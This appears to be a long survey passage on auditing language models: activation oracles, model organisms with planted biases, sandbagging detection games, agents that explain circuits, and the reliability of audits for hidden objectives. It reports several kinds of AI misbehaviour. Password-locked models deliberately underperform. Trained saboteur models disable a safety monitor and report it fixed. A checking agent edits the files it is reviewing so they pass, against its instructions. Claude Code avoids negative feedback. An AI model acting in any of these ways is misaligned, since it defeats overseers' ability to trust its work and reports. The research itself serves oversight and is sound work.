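Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the target's original model. They run the target on a prompt and record the activations at some of its tokens. The oracle gets its own prompt, which contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and the question. Early in the oracle's computation, they add the recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

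$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The rescaling means that the oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its size.

Training used about one million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant is supposed to use. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. The rest, about 600,000, require the oracle to predict the words just before or after the recorded tokens. These are easy to collect because a program can produce them from any text.

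The oracles were trained only on activations from models that had not been fine-tuned, but they could still extract some information that fine-tuning had added. In one test on 20 models that each hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Minder and colleagues had built an agent that used results from activation differences to identify a model's fine-tuning. When the researchers gave this agent an oracle's answers instead, it did about as well, even though the oracle had not been tuned for the task.

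#### When they invent answers

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong, and answer even when they have little basis to, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released oracles for Qwen 3, and a judge model rated 49.4% of their answers to questions about a model's reasoning as vague or generic. When the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it, it kept giving the same numbers, including 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8,369.

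Correct answers can also be misleading, because training on nearby words teaches the oracle to reconstruct the text around an activation, which is called text inversion. If the target has just written about modular arithmetic, an oracle can say that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty. To rule this out, the researchers took activations from identical phrases in the target's reasoning on problems with and without a vital piece of information. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified what was missing.

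The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. When a Chinese model censored an answer about Tiananmen Square, its oracle could describe what was missing, but the oracle had started as a copy of that model and had learned the same facts. On some of these prompts, it revealed more without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, recommends repeating every test without activations as a standard check.

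The oracles did better when the task was close to their training or had a fixed set of answers. They detected that someone was steering a model towards talking like a pirate before its text visibly changed. They also picked the correct explanation out of four for a change in the model's reasoning 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the words at that point, although this test had only 15 questions.

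*When activation oracles learn not to read* reports another problem, which is that an oracle trained on top of a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's secret word. An auditor should therefore build the oracle from a version of the model that hasn't learned to keep the secret, as Karvonen and colleagues did, though this may be impossible if the behaviour arose early in training. Better training data helps with some of the other faults, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports only modest improvements in invented and vague answers.

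#### How to tell when an oracle is right

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. It tested four oracles on the secret-word task, where they were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking the oracle how confident it was didn't work. In one example where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer. One of the four oracles gave higher confidence on average to wrong answers than to right ones.

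Repeating the question worked better. The researchers sampled 20 answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{20}$ and measured how often the most common one appeared:

$$c = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat a_i = \mathrm{mode}(\hat a_{1:20})\right]$$

For "blue", this gave 75% confidence to the right answer and 10% to the wrong one. Giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words and comparing the probability it assigned to each worked even better. This raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one.

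An auditing agent could do something similar with its ten guesses, but the probabilities will add up to 100% even if the true behaviour isn't on the list. Agreement between samples can also mislead, because an oracle that outputs 10 for every sum is perfectly consistent. So the agent also needs to ask the oracle the same question about activations from an ordinary model, and discard any answer that appears for both models.

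### Models that state their bias

In AuditBench, the agent has to discover which topic matters. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied a narrower problem, in which the auditor sees the suspicious answers from the start and has to explain them. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases on medical questions:

- diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman
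- choosing aggressive treatment when the patient is young
- choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian

Training rewarded only the choice of answer. The researchers later had the models reason step by step, so any explanation the models gave was a product of their earlier training. A model might give the patient's race as a reason for the low dose, or it might give another reason.

An agent running on Gemma 4 31B audited 163 of these models. It began each audit with ten biased answers and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. It could also use honesty steering, SAE features or a refined logit lens, but each use counted as two turns. A judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

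Chat-only audits tended to go better the more often a model's written reasoning openly used the patient's race, sex or age to justify the biased answer (rank correlation 0.79). If this figure pools the three biases, some of the correlation may reflect differences between them, since race was the easiest to find and age the hardest. Still, open reasoning plausibly helps, because an auditor who can read the real reason in the transcript doesn't need to look inside the model.

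All three white-box tools helped with race, the easiest bias, but they did not help most where the model's reasoning revealed least. With age, honesty steering lowered the auditor's results by 0.21, and it also hurt results in AuditBench.

Wang and colleagues also show that the way researchers build a model organism affects which tools seem to work. They retrained 80 models from an earlier benchmark to learn the same hidden rules with less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing ordinary chat into the training data to hide the traces of fine-tuning, but this made the medical models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. A ranking of tools from one set of organisms may therefore partly reflect side effects of training that a real model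 wouldn't have.

### When the model hides an ability

A model can also hide something by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to make a dangerous ability look weak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human experts could detect it. A red team produced five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits or other odd features. A blue team had to find the two sandbaggers.

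The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling every model harmless would have gotten three right. It gave all three harmless models at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, and wrote that it would deploy only Cedar, which was a sandbagger.

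Cedar shows why reading transcripts failed. It was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, including its mistakes. One of the harmless models, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. Both answered like a small model, but the blue team put the chance of sandbagging at 25% for Cedar and 95% for Yew.

Even the blue team's one correct verdict was partly luck. It flagged the other sandbagger, Oak, but was most confident about a set of reasoning tasks on which Oak was performing normally. Oak deliberately underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of tools in its prompt was indented with four spaces rather than two.

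The probes detected deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better verdicts. The blue team didn't trust them enough, partly because they also reacted to harmless habits such as using too many double negatives. This distrust was reasonable, since the team had no good way to tell the probes' correct alarms from their false ones. Still, experienced people can have the same trouble as Haiku 4.5 in getting from a tool's output to the right conclusion.

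In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, which raised its score to two out of five. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges and only learned later that it worked there. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

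Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a way to remove sandbagging before a test, whether or not anyone can detect it. They caution that it may work less well on a model that underperforms because of its own goals, since a password-locked model may be easier to retrain. Their study had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

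## Telling a discovery from a remembered or guessed answer

Researchers can grade an agent on AuditBench because they planted the behaviours, and on FIND because they wrote the functions. Nobody planted the mechanisms of an ordinary language model, so the closest thing to a correct answer is what human researchers have published. A common test is whether the agent reaches the same conclusions. But the published answer may be wrong, and the agent's language model may have been trained on it.

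Haklay and colleagues studied both problems with the agent from the opening section, which explains circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model, usually a set of attention heads, that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. The researchers took each circuit from earlier work and asked the agent only what the circuit's parts do.

### The agent and the six tasks

For each task, Claude Opus 4.1 received 20 prompts and studied one component of the circuit at a time. It could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, which show the tokens a head takes information from. A fourth tool numbered the tokens in a prompt so that the agent could apply the other tools to the right one.

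The agent's instructions required patching, because the other tools only read the model. After the agent had described every component, Claude grouped the components by function, separately for each token position and without running more experiments. The researchers supplied the positions, which probably made the grouping easier, since heads that act at different positions could not end up in the same group.

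The last column of this table is the share of components in the largest published group:

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Published groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | End a war that began in 1732 in a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
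| Acronyms | Finish "CE" for Chief Executive Officer | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

MLPs are the blocks of neurons that process each token separately.

#### Three measures of agreement

The judge, GPT-5, read an explanation from the agent and chose the published description that fit it best. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components that the judge matched to the right published group.

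The second measure, cluster functionality accuracy, applies the same test to the agent's descriptions of whole groups. Suppose the agent forms $m$ groups, and $r_j$ of the $n_j$ components in group $j$ really belong to the published group that the judge chose for it. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1} + \frac{r_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

A program computes the third measure, component assignment accuracy, without using the judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published groups to maximize agreement, then calculates the share of components in matching groups. An agent that correctly grouped three heads but misdescribed what they do would get full credit for them on this measure and none on the second.

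An agent can score high on these measures without explaining the components well. An agent that gave every component the description of the largest group would get 67% on the first measure for Greater-Than and 63% for entity tracking. The judge also must pick one of the published descriptions, so an explanation only needs to be closer to the right one than to the others to count as correct.

#### No clear gain from the experiments

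Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times and grouped the results of each analysis five times, for 15 groupings per task. The agent made 6,382 tool calls. For comparison, a one-shot system gave Claude the output of the same tools on ten of the prompts, with ten randomly chosen prompts for patching. Claude then explained each component in a single pass.

Both systems scored fairly high, but neither consistently matched the experts, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Choosing its own experiments either didn't help the agent or helped in ways that agreement with published work can't measure.

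### When the published label is doubtful

The score counts any disagreement with a published description as the agent's mistake. One disagreement was about head 2.6 of Pythia-160M (layer 2, head 6). The published circuit comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which traced circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The published label for head 2.6 is "previous-token head", meaning that it copies information from each token to the next.

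The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

That is too often to be chance in a passage of any length, so the head does favour the previous token. But it attends most to something else more than half the time. The 42% comes from general text, while the label describes the head's role in the IOI task, where it could behave more consistently. Tigges and colleagues found that heads can lose a function during training while the circuit still solves the task the same way, so a label for a single head may not hold for another version of the same model.

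The second case is larger. In the entity tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads are labeled "value fetcher", a label for heads that attend to the object in the box in question and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in at least half of the examples, and head 14.13 did so in 2%. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in 66% of examples. Some of these heads may still contribute a little to the right answer, but an agent could lose marks for accurately reporting that head 24.5 often promotes the wrong object.

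### What the score leaves out

Haklay and colleagues published part of one run, in which the agent studied head 9.9 in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. In the first results, the head attended strongly to the person who was about to receive something. The agent wrote five hypotheses, then tested them with other verbs ("talked to"), with the names in the opposite order and with three people in the sentence. The one-shot system can't run tests like these because it can't write its own prompts.

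The agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies human recipients and does not respond to companies or other non-human entities. The published account is that the head copies the recipient's name and has no such limit. A judge would probably match the agent's report to the published group whether or not the limit is real, so the agent would get no credit for discovering it and no penalty for making it up.

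Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, graded the process as well as the answers. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, writes up to three hypotheses about it, and designs and runs interventions to test them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters scored from 0 to 2 whether each planned intervention would actually test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, averaging 1.71, but only 52% of its code ran without errors across the full benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran successfully 93% of the time, but its plans averaged 1.24.

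These differences barely show up in the final answers. Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, so that the agent's first hypothesis became its answer. The share of circuits whose task the agent identified correctly then fell by 1 percentage point with the weakest model, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most of the score evidently came from the first hypothesis.

They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Someone scoring only the answers couldn't distinguish these four cases from real investigations.

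### An agent that already knew the circuit

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small is one of the best-known results in interpretability. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe it from memory, without tools or web access. In the five groups of attention heads that appear in the published excerpt, Claude named all 16 heads from the original analysis in their correct roles, and its only errors were two extra heads in one group.

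This had not been apparent from the agent's runs. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, which might suggest that it had worked them out rather than recalled them. One of the few clues came from the one-shot system, which described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern, a term from the original paper.

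The judge, GPT-5, also had some memory of the circuit. When the researchers asked about it, GPT-5 got the main name movers right, but gave the paper the wrong title and confused two groups of early heads. This memory could affect the scores if the judge saw the agent's reports in full. The published report on head 9.9, for example, starts with the layer and head number, so the judge could match the head to its published role without considering the explanation. Removing the numbers before judging would prevent this.

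#### Good guesses

An agent can also do well without remembering the answer. Claude repeatedly reported that it didn't recognise the entity tracking circuit. It then suggested roughly the published account, in which some heads link each object to its box, others carry this information forward, and late heads look up the right box and copy the object.

Claude was less accurate about the details. It suggested that such circuits usually have early heads in layers 0 to 3 and late heads in layers 8 to 11, while the heads in the published circuit run from layer 1 to layer 29. But the judge compares only descriptions of function, so errors about layers do not lower the score. Haklay and colleagues point out that guessing is easier because researchers have studied few circuits and there are few plausible explanations.

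#### Checks from other fields

Researchers who test agents on published science have the same problem. One of the checks they have tried is to make the agent answer without its tools. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which has agents reproduce results from astrophysics papers, did this and measured memorisation rates below 9%, though it cautions that the true rate could be higher. On a circuit task, this check would show how much of the score an agent could earn from the prompts alone.

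The same check is useful for the agent's tools. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied methods that use a language model to describe another model's activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a Llama 3 model trained to read activations was right 64% of the time. Llama 3 did equally well from the text alone. The questions could not show whether the method had read anything from the target model, because the describing model could answer them from memory.

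*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) checks whether agents can identify the paper behind anonymised data and code. They rarely could, which makes direct recall less likely. However, Claude made a good guess about the entity tracking circuit even though it couldn't identify the source.

A third check uses publication dates. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compared an agent's scores on papers from before and after its model's training cutoff, separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. It found no strong sign of memorisation, but the groups were small and cutoff dates are approximate.

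Khan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by building their benchmark from 84 small transformers that implement known programs and leaving out the two that perform the IOI task. They also tested an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B whose description was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they used. Claude correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, GPT-5.4 explained 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only 1. Gemini had identified the most tasks on the synthetic circuits (83%), but here it often treated a component's logit-lens output as proof that the component affected the answer. Ten components are too few for a ranking, but the reversal suggests that success on synthetic circuits may not carry over to circuits in real models.

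### Mixing the results with noise

Haklay and colleagues also tested whether Claude was using its experiments on the IOI task or only its memory. They took each result and mixed it with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

For example, the shuffled copy of an attention pattern has the same attention weights on the wrong tokens. The system gets the true results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. The researchers tried $\alpha = 0$ and six values from 0.5 to 1, with three random seeds for each. Scores barely changed up to 0.7, then dropped substantially for both the agent and the one-shot system.

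The drop shows that the experimental results influence the answers. An agent that recited the circuit would have scored the same at every noise level.

It doesn't show that the results were enough on their own. Claude is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so even an agent that remembers the right answer might abandon it when the data clearly contradict it. Memory could also make weak evidence sufficient, because an agent that already remembers the six published roles needs much less data to choose between them than one that has to think of them first.

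The flat part of the curve is also ambiguous, because either memory or the way the noise works would explain it. In one IOI prompt, head 9.9 gives 0.87 of its attention to the recipient's name. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the name keeps about $0.3 \times 0.87 = 0.26$ and some random token gets about $0.7 \times 0.87 = 0.61$, so the wrong token looks more important. But if each prompt has its own shuffle, the wrong token will be different every time, while the recipient will keep its 0.26. An agent can still see the pattern by comparing ten prompts.

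Repeating the test on a circuit that Claude doesn't know would help separate these explanations. If scores there dropped at a much lower noise level, memory was probably helping on the IOI task.

An even better test would make memory and evidence lead to different answers. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulations of real laboratories, does this by changing the hidden truth while keeping the wording of the task. In 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new truth. To test an agent on a circuit, researchers could give it data from head 7.3 and say the data come from head 9.9. An agent working from memory would say that the head copies the recipient's name, whereas the data would show that it stops the model from repeating the giver's name.

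### A score that needs no published answer

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to grade groups of heads without human explanations. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model.

An attention head has two parts. The first, the KQ circuit, decides which tokens to read from, and the second, the OV circuit, decides what to write. If $X$ holds the activations for each token, then, leaving out the mask that hides later tokens,

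$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,X\,W_V W_O$$

where $d$ is the size of the key and query vectors. The researchers swap the KQ weights ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) of heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ and run the model. They then compare its next-token probabilities $q$ with the original probabilities $p$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

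KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The JSD is zero if the swap changes nothing. Its square root is a true distance, which means that going from one set of probabilities to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The researchers repeat this for the OV weights ($W_V$ and $W_O$) and average the two:

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

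They measured this on 40 prompts for every pair of heads in a circuit. In the IOI circuit, head 10.0, a name mover, was closer to the other name movers than to heads from the other groups.

#### The silhouette score

The silhouette score turns these distances into a grade for a whole grouping. For a head $h$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Then

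$$s(h) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Suppose a name mover has an average distance of 0.1 from the other name movers and 0.3 from the nearest other group. Its score is $(0.3 - 0.1)/0.3 = 0.67$. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The grade for the grouping is the average over all heads. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the results were as follows:

| Grouping | Average score | Best run |
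|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 ± 0.07 | |
| Published by experts | 0.21 | |
| Agent | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 |
| One-shot system | −0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.21 |

Random groupings score below zero because $b$ uses the nearest of several other groups, and one of those is usually closer to the head than its own group.

Both systems did much better than random and, on average, much worse than the experts. The agent's lead over the one-shot system is about the size of the variation between runs, so it could easily be chance. The agent's score is also close to 0, which is what a system would get by putting every head in its own group, since by the usual convention a head alone in its group scores 0.

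Across runs on the IOI task, groupings with higher silhouette scores usually matched the experts' published groups better (a rank correlation of 0.74). The correlation was weaker in three of the other tasks and close to zero (0.03) for IOI in Pythia-160M. Four of the seven published groups in that circuit contain a single head, so the score has little to measure. Greater-Than is missing from the comparison, presumably because all eight of its heads belong to one published group.

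The distance could mislead an agent because swapping two heads that hardly affect the output changes little, so the heads look similar even if they do completely different things. The score also grades only the grouping. If the agent grouped the name movers together but described them as heads that count commas, it would get the same score as with a correct description.

### Adapting the tests to claims about objectives

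Haklay and colleagues tested these methods only on circuits, so we can only infer whether they would work for claims about a model's objective. The methods are needed more for such claims, because an ordinary model has no published objective to check them against.

A claim about an objective is also a claim about grouping, since it implies that certain behaviours have the same cause. An auditor could therefore replace the distance between heads with a distance between behaviours. Let $\Delta_{ik}$ be the change in how often the model shows behaviour $i$ after intervention $k$, such as ablating a feature or adding a new belief to the prompt. With $m$ interventions, the distance between behaviours $i$ and $j$ would be

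$$\mathrm{dist}(i, j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|\Delta_{ik} - \Delta_{jk}\right|$$

Suppose a model recommends bottled water, promotes savings accounts and adds atomic numbers to its answers. One agent reports a commercial bias, which covers the first two behaviours but not the third. Another reports a single goal behind all three. Suppose also that ablating a feature for errors in reward models reduces the three behaviours by 20, 18 and 19 percentage points, and leaves an ordinary behaviour, such as greeting the user, unchanged. The effect on bottled water then differs by 2 points from the effect on savings accounts, by 1 from that on atomic numbers and by 20 from that on greetings. The silhouette score for bottled water is $(1 - 2)/2 = -0.5$ under the first agent's grouping and $(20 - 1.5)/20 = 0.93$ under the second's.

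The ordinary behaviours matter because some interventions affect everything. Telling the model to stop all its odd behaviours, or steering it so strongly that it breaks, would make unrelated habits look like parts of a single goal. The score would also not show what the goal is, because an agent that attributed all three behaviours to a love of chemistry would get the same 0.93 as one that attributed them to reward models.

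Marks and colleagues have published the hidden goal of the best-known auditing game, along with examples of the behaviours, so the game now has the same weakness as the IOI circuit. An agent running on a recent model might recognise chocolate in a sushi recipe and name the goal from memory. The approach of *TwinLab-Bench* could help with that. Researchers could train a second model to show the same behaviours for a different reason, for example because it imitates a fictional character with these habits. An agent that still reported reward models as the cause would be relying on memory, or on a guess that fits the behaviours, rather than on its experiments.

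## Checking an agent's report before accepting it

A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can still start by rerunning the agent's code and comparing the results with the report. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that runs on Claude Code and automates this check for interpretability research.

### Running the code again

MechEvalAgent works from the project's plan, code, data, final report and a walkthrough of the code. Separate agents fill in yes-or-no checklists that cover:

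- coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, and the report includes error bars or a statistical test
- reproducibility, such as whether the code runs and whether a fresh run gives the same results
- generalisability, meaning whether the finding holds for a new model and new data

A new session of the same language model repeats the experiments using the plan and the code. It can't see the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the old and new results and accepts a deviation of up to 5%.

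Bai and colleagues ran the system on 30 projects. Research agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating known work, such as the IOI circuit, and half by studying open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People had written the other ten. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a project failed a check if any of the three reviews failed it:

| Check | Projects that failed |
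|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility check | Over 90% |
| At least one coherence check | 80% |
| The report includes error bars or a statistical test | 80% |
| The code follows the plan | 23.3% |
| The report justifies its choices and conclusions | 23.3% |
| The effects are large enough to matter | 6.7% |

All 20 of the agents' projects failed the check for error bars or tests, as did four of the ten human-written ones. Many of the reproducibility failures were less serious, such as a missing package or an array of the wrong shape, and the research agent often fixed them a few steps later.

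Counting a project as failed when any one of three reviews fails it inflates these rates. If a single review wrongly fails a sound project 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one of three reviews will wrongly fail it 27% of the time. A majority vote lowers this to about 3%. The check for error bars or tests still failed 80% of projects under a majority vote, so the counting rule alone doesn't explain its high failure rate.

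#### Agreement with human experts

Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists, with one author reviewing each project. Their answers matched MechEvalAgent's on 86.4% of the checks for the repeated studies and 80.5% for the other two groups. A majority vote raised overall agreement to 89.4%.

Much of this agreement is on checks that both the experts and MechEvalAgent marked as passed. The experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of those plus 51 others, so they agreed on just under half of the 138 failures that either reported. Bai and colleagues count the 51 as problems that the experts missed, but some are debatable. Agreement was lowest, at 30% to 40%, on whether code was redundant, because MechEvalAgent objected to copied blocks that the experts accepted.

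The experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the research agent reported a score of +0.13 for one neuron as if it applied to the whole task, but the score came only from the translation part.

MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes on an agent's project, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours across all 30 projects. Versions of the system that couldn't run the code, whether or not they could read it, agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time and gave too many projects failing verdicts.

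#### A number that did not replicate

In one project, a research agent looked for the parts of a model that complete acronyms. One measure it used to evaluate its circuit was logit correlation, which it reported as 0.66. The human expert found nothing wrong, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three reviews, about 9% higher. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset.

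The correct figure was better than the reported one, so the agent had not chosen those examples to inflate its result. The gap may not mean much, because if the measure is an ordinary correlation across examples, a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 0.12, twice the gap. The rerun showed that the agent had taken a shortcut without disclosing it, but did not change the conclusion about the circuit.

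A reviewer could catch wrong conclusions in other reports by comparing the text with the recorded numbers. In the IOI project, the research agent wrote that the results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The same comparison would have caught the entries in Anthropic's list of 139 behaviours that the agent seems to have copied from training documents without testing.

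#### Checking the checker

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files of a project it was checking so that it could pass the project, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its file access and tracked every change. They also found that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to justify a pass. A reviewer should therefore give the checking agent a read-only copy of the project and review borderline passes personally.

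An exact rerun will repeat any flaw in the experiment's design. For example, if an agent steers a model towards honesty and the model falsely confesses, a reviewer who runs the same code will probably get the same false confession.

### Running the same audit on clean models

To check whether an agent reports hidden objectives that don't exist, the reviewer can run the audit on a model that has no hidden objective, with the same instructions, tools and time limit. If the agent reports a hidden objective there too, its report on the real target is weak evidence.

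Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audits on five models, all of which started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. Two were clean: the starting model itself, and a copy with extra training on documents about how Claude should behave. The other three had learned from examples to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to conceal it. For instance, when a crashing safety monitor needed fixing, one of them made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and then reported the monitor as fixed.

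Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He judged all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each clean model less than 50%.

The automated agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The clean models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which hid the difference between the clean models and the saboteurs in the average scores. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

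#### What five models can show

Three detections out of three and no false accusations out of two are perfect scores, but they are compatible with a poor audit. Suppose the audit detects a saboteur with probability $d$ and accuses a clean model with probability $f$. The 95% one-sided bounds are the values at which a perfect score would still occur 5% of the time:

$$d^3 = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \sqrt[3]{0.05} \approx 0.37, \qquad (1-f)^2 = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; f = 1 - \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78$$

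The true detection rate could be as low as 37%, and the false-accusation rate as high as 78%. The agent without Bowman found one of three saboteurs, so by the same method its detection rate could be anywhere from 2% to 86%.

Narrowing these bounds takes many more clean models. An audit that makes no false accusations needs 59 clean models to show that $f$ is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Bowman had two hours for five models, so at that pace 299 models would take a person about 120 hours.

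The result also depends on which clean models the reviewer uses. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the auditors accused all three harmless models, which had distracting habits. By the same calculation, their false-accusation rate on such models was at least 37%. A fair test should probably include both ordinary models and harmless models with odd habits, because a real model that attracts an auditor's attention will usually have such habits.

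### What a positive finding is worth

The value of an accusation also depends on how common hidden objectives are. If a share $\pi$ of models have one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accused model does:

$$P(\text{hidden objective} \mid \text{accused}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective, and an audit detects 90% of them and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. It will accuse 9 models correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only 15% of its accusations will be true. Here are the results for other rates:

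| Detection rate | False-accusation rate | True accusations if 1% of models have a hidden objective | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 42% | 5% | 8% | 48% |
| 42% | 1% | 30% | 82% |

The first row uses the detection rate observed in the test with saboteurs and the highest false-accusation rate consistent with that test's results. At those rates, an accusation would give the reviewer almost no information. The 42% is the success rate of Anthropic's pooling agent in the reward-model game. Nobody has published that agent's false-accusation rate.

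Better detection can't make up for a high false-accusation rate when hidden objectives are rare. If $f$ were 5% and $\pi$ were 1%, only 17% of an audit's accusations would be correct, even if it never missed a hidden objective. At that prevalence, $f$ has to be about 1% or less for an accusation to be more likely true than false. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured the detection and false-accusation rates of people who reviewed research records with AI assistance. They calculated that if 1% of records were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged.

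The false-accusation rate $f$ is much lower for some kinds of evidence than for others, so a reviewer should estimate it for the kind of evidence in the report. Treutlein and colleagues used two graders to score their models. One looked for any flaw that might be deliberate and found some even in the clean models. The other counted only clear signs, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain, and found none in the clean models. A transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor is much stronger evidence than an agent's statement that it is 95% confident.

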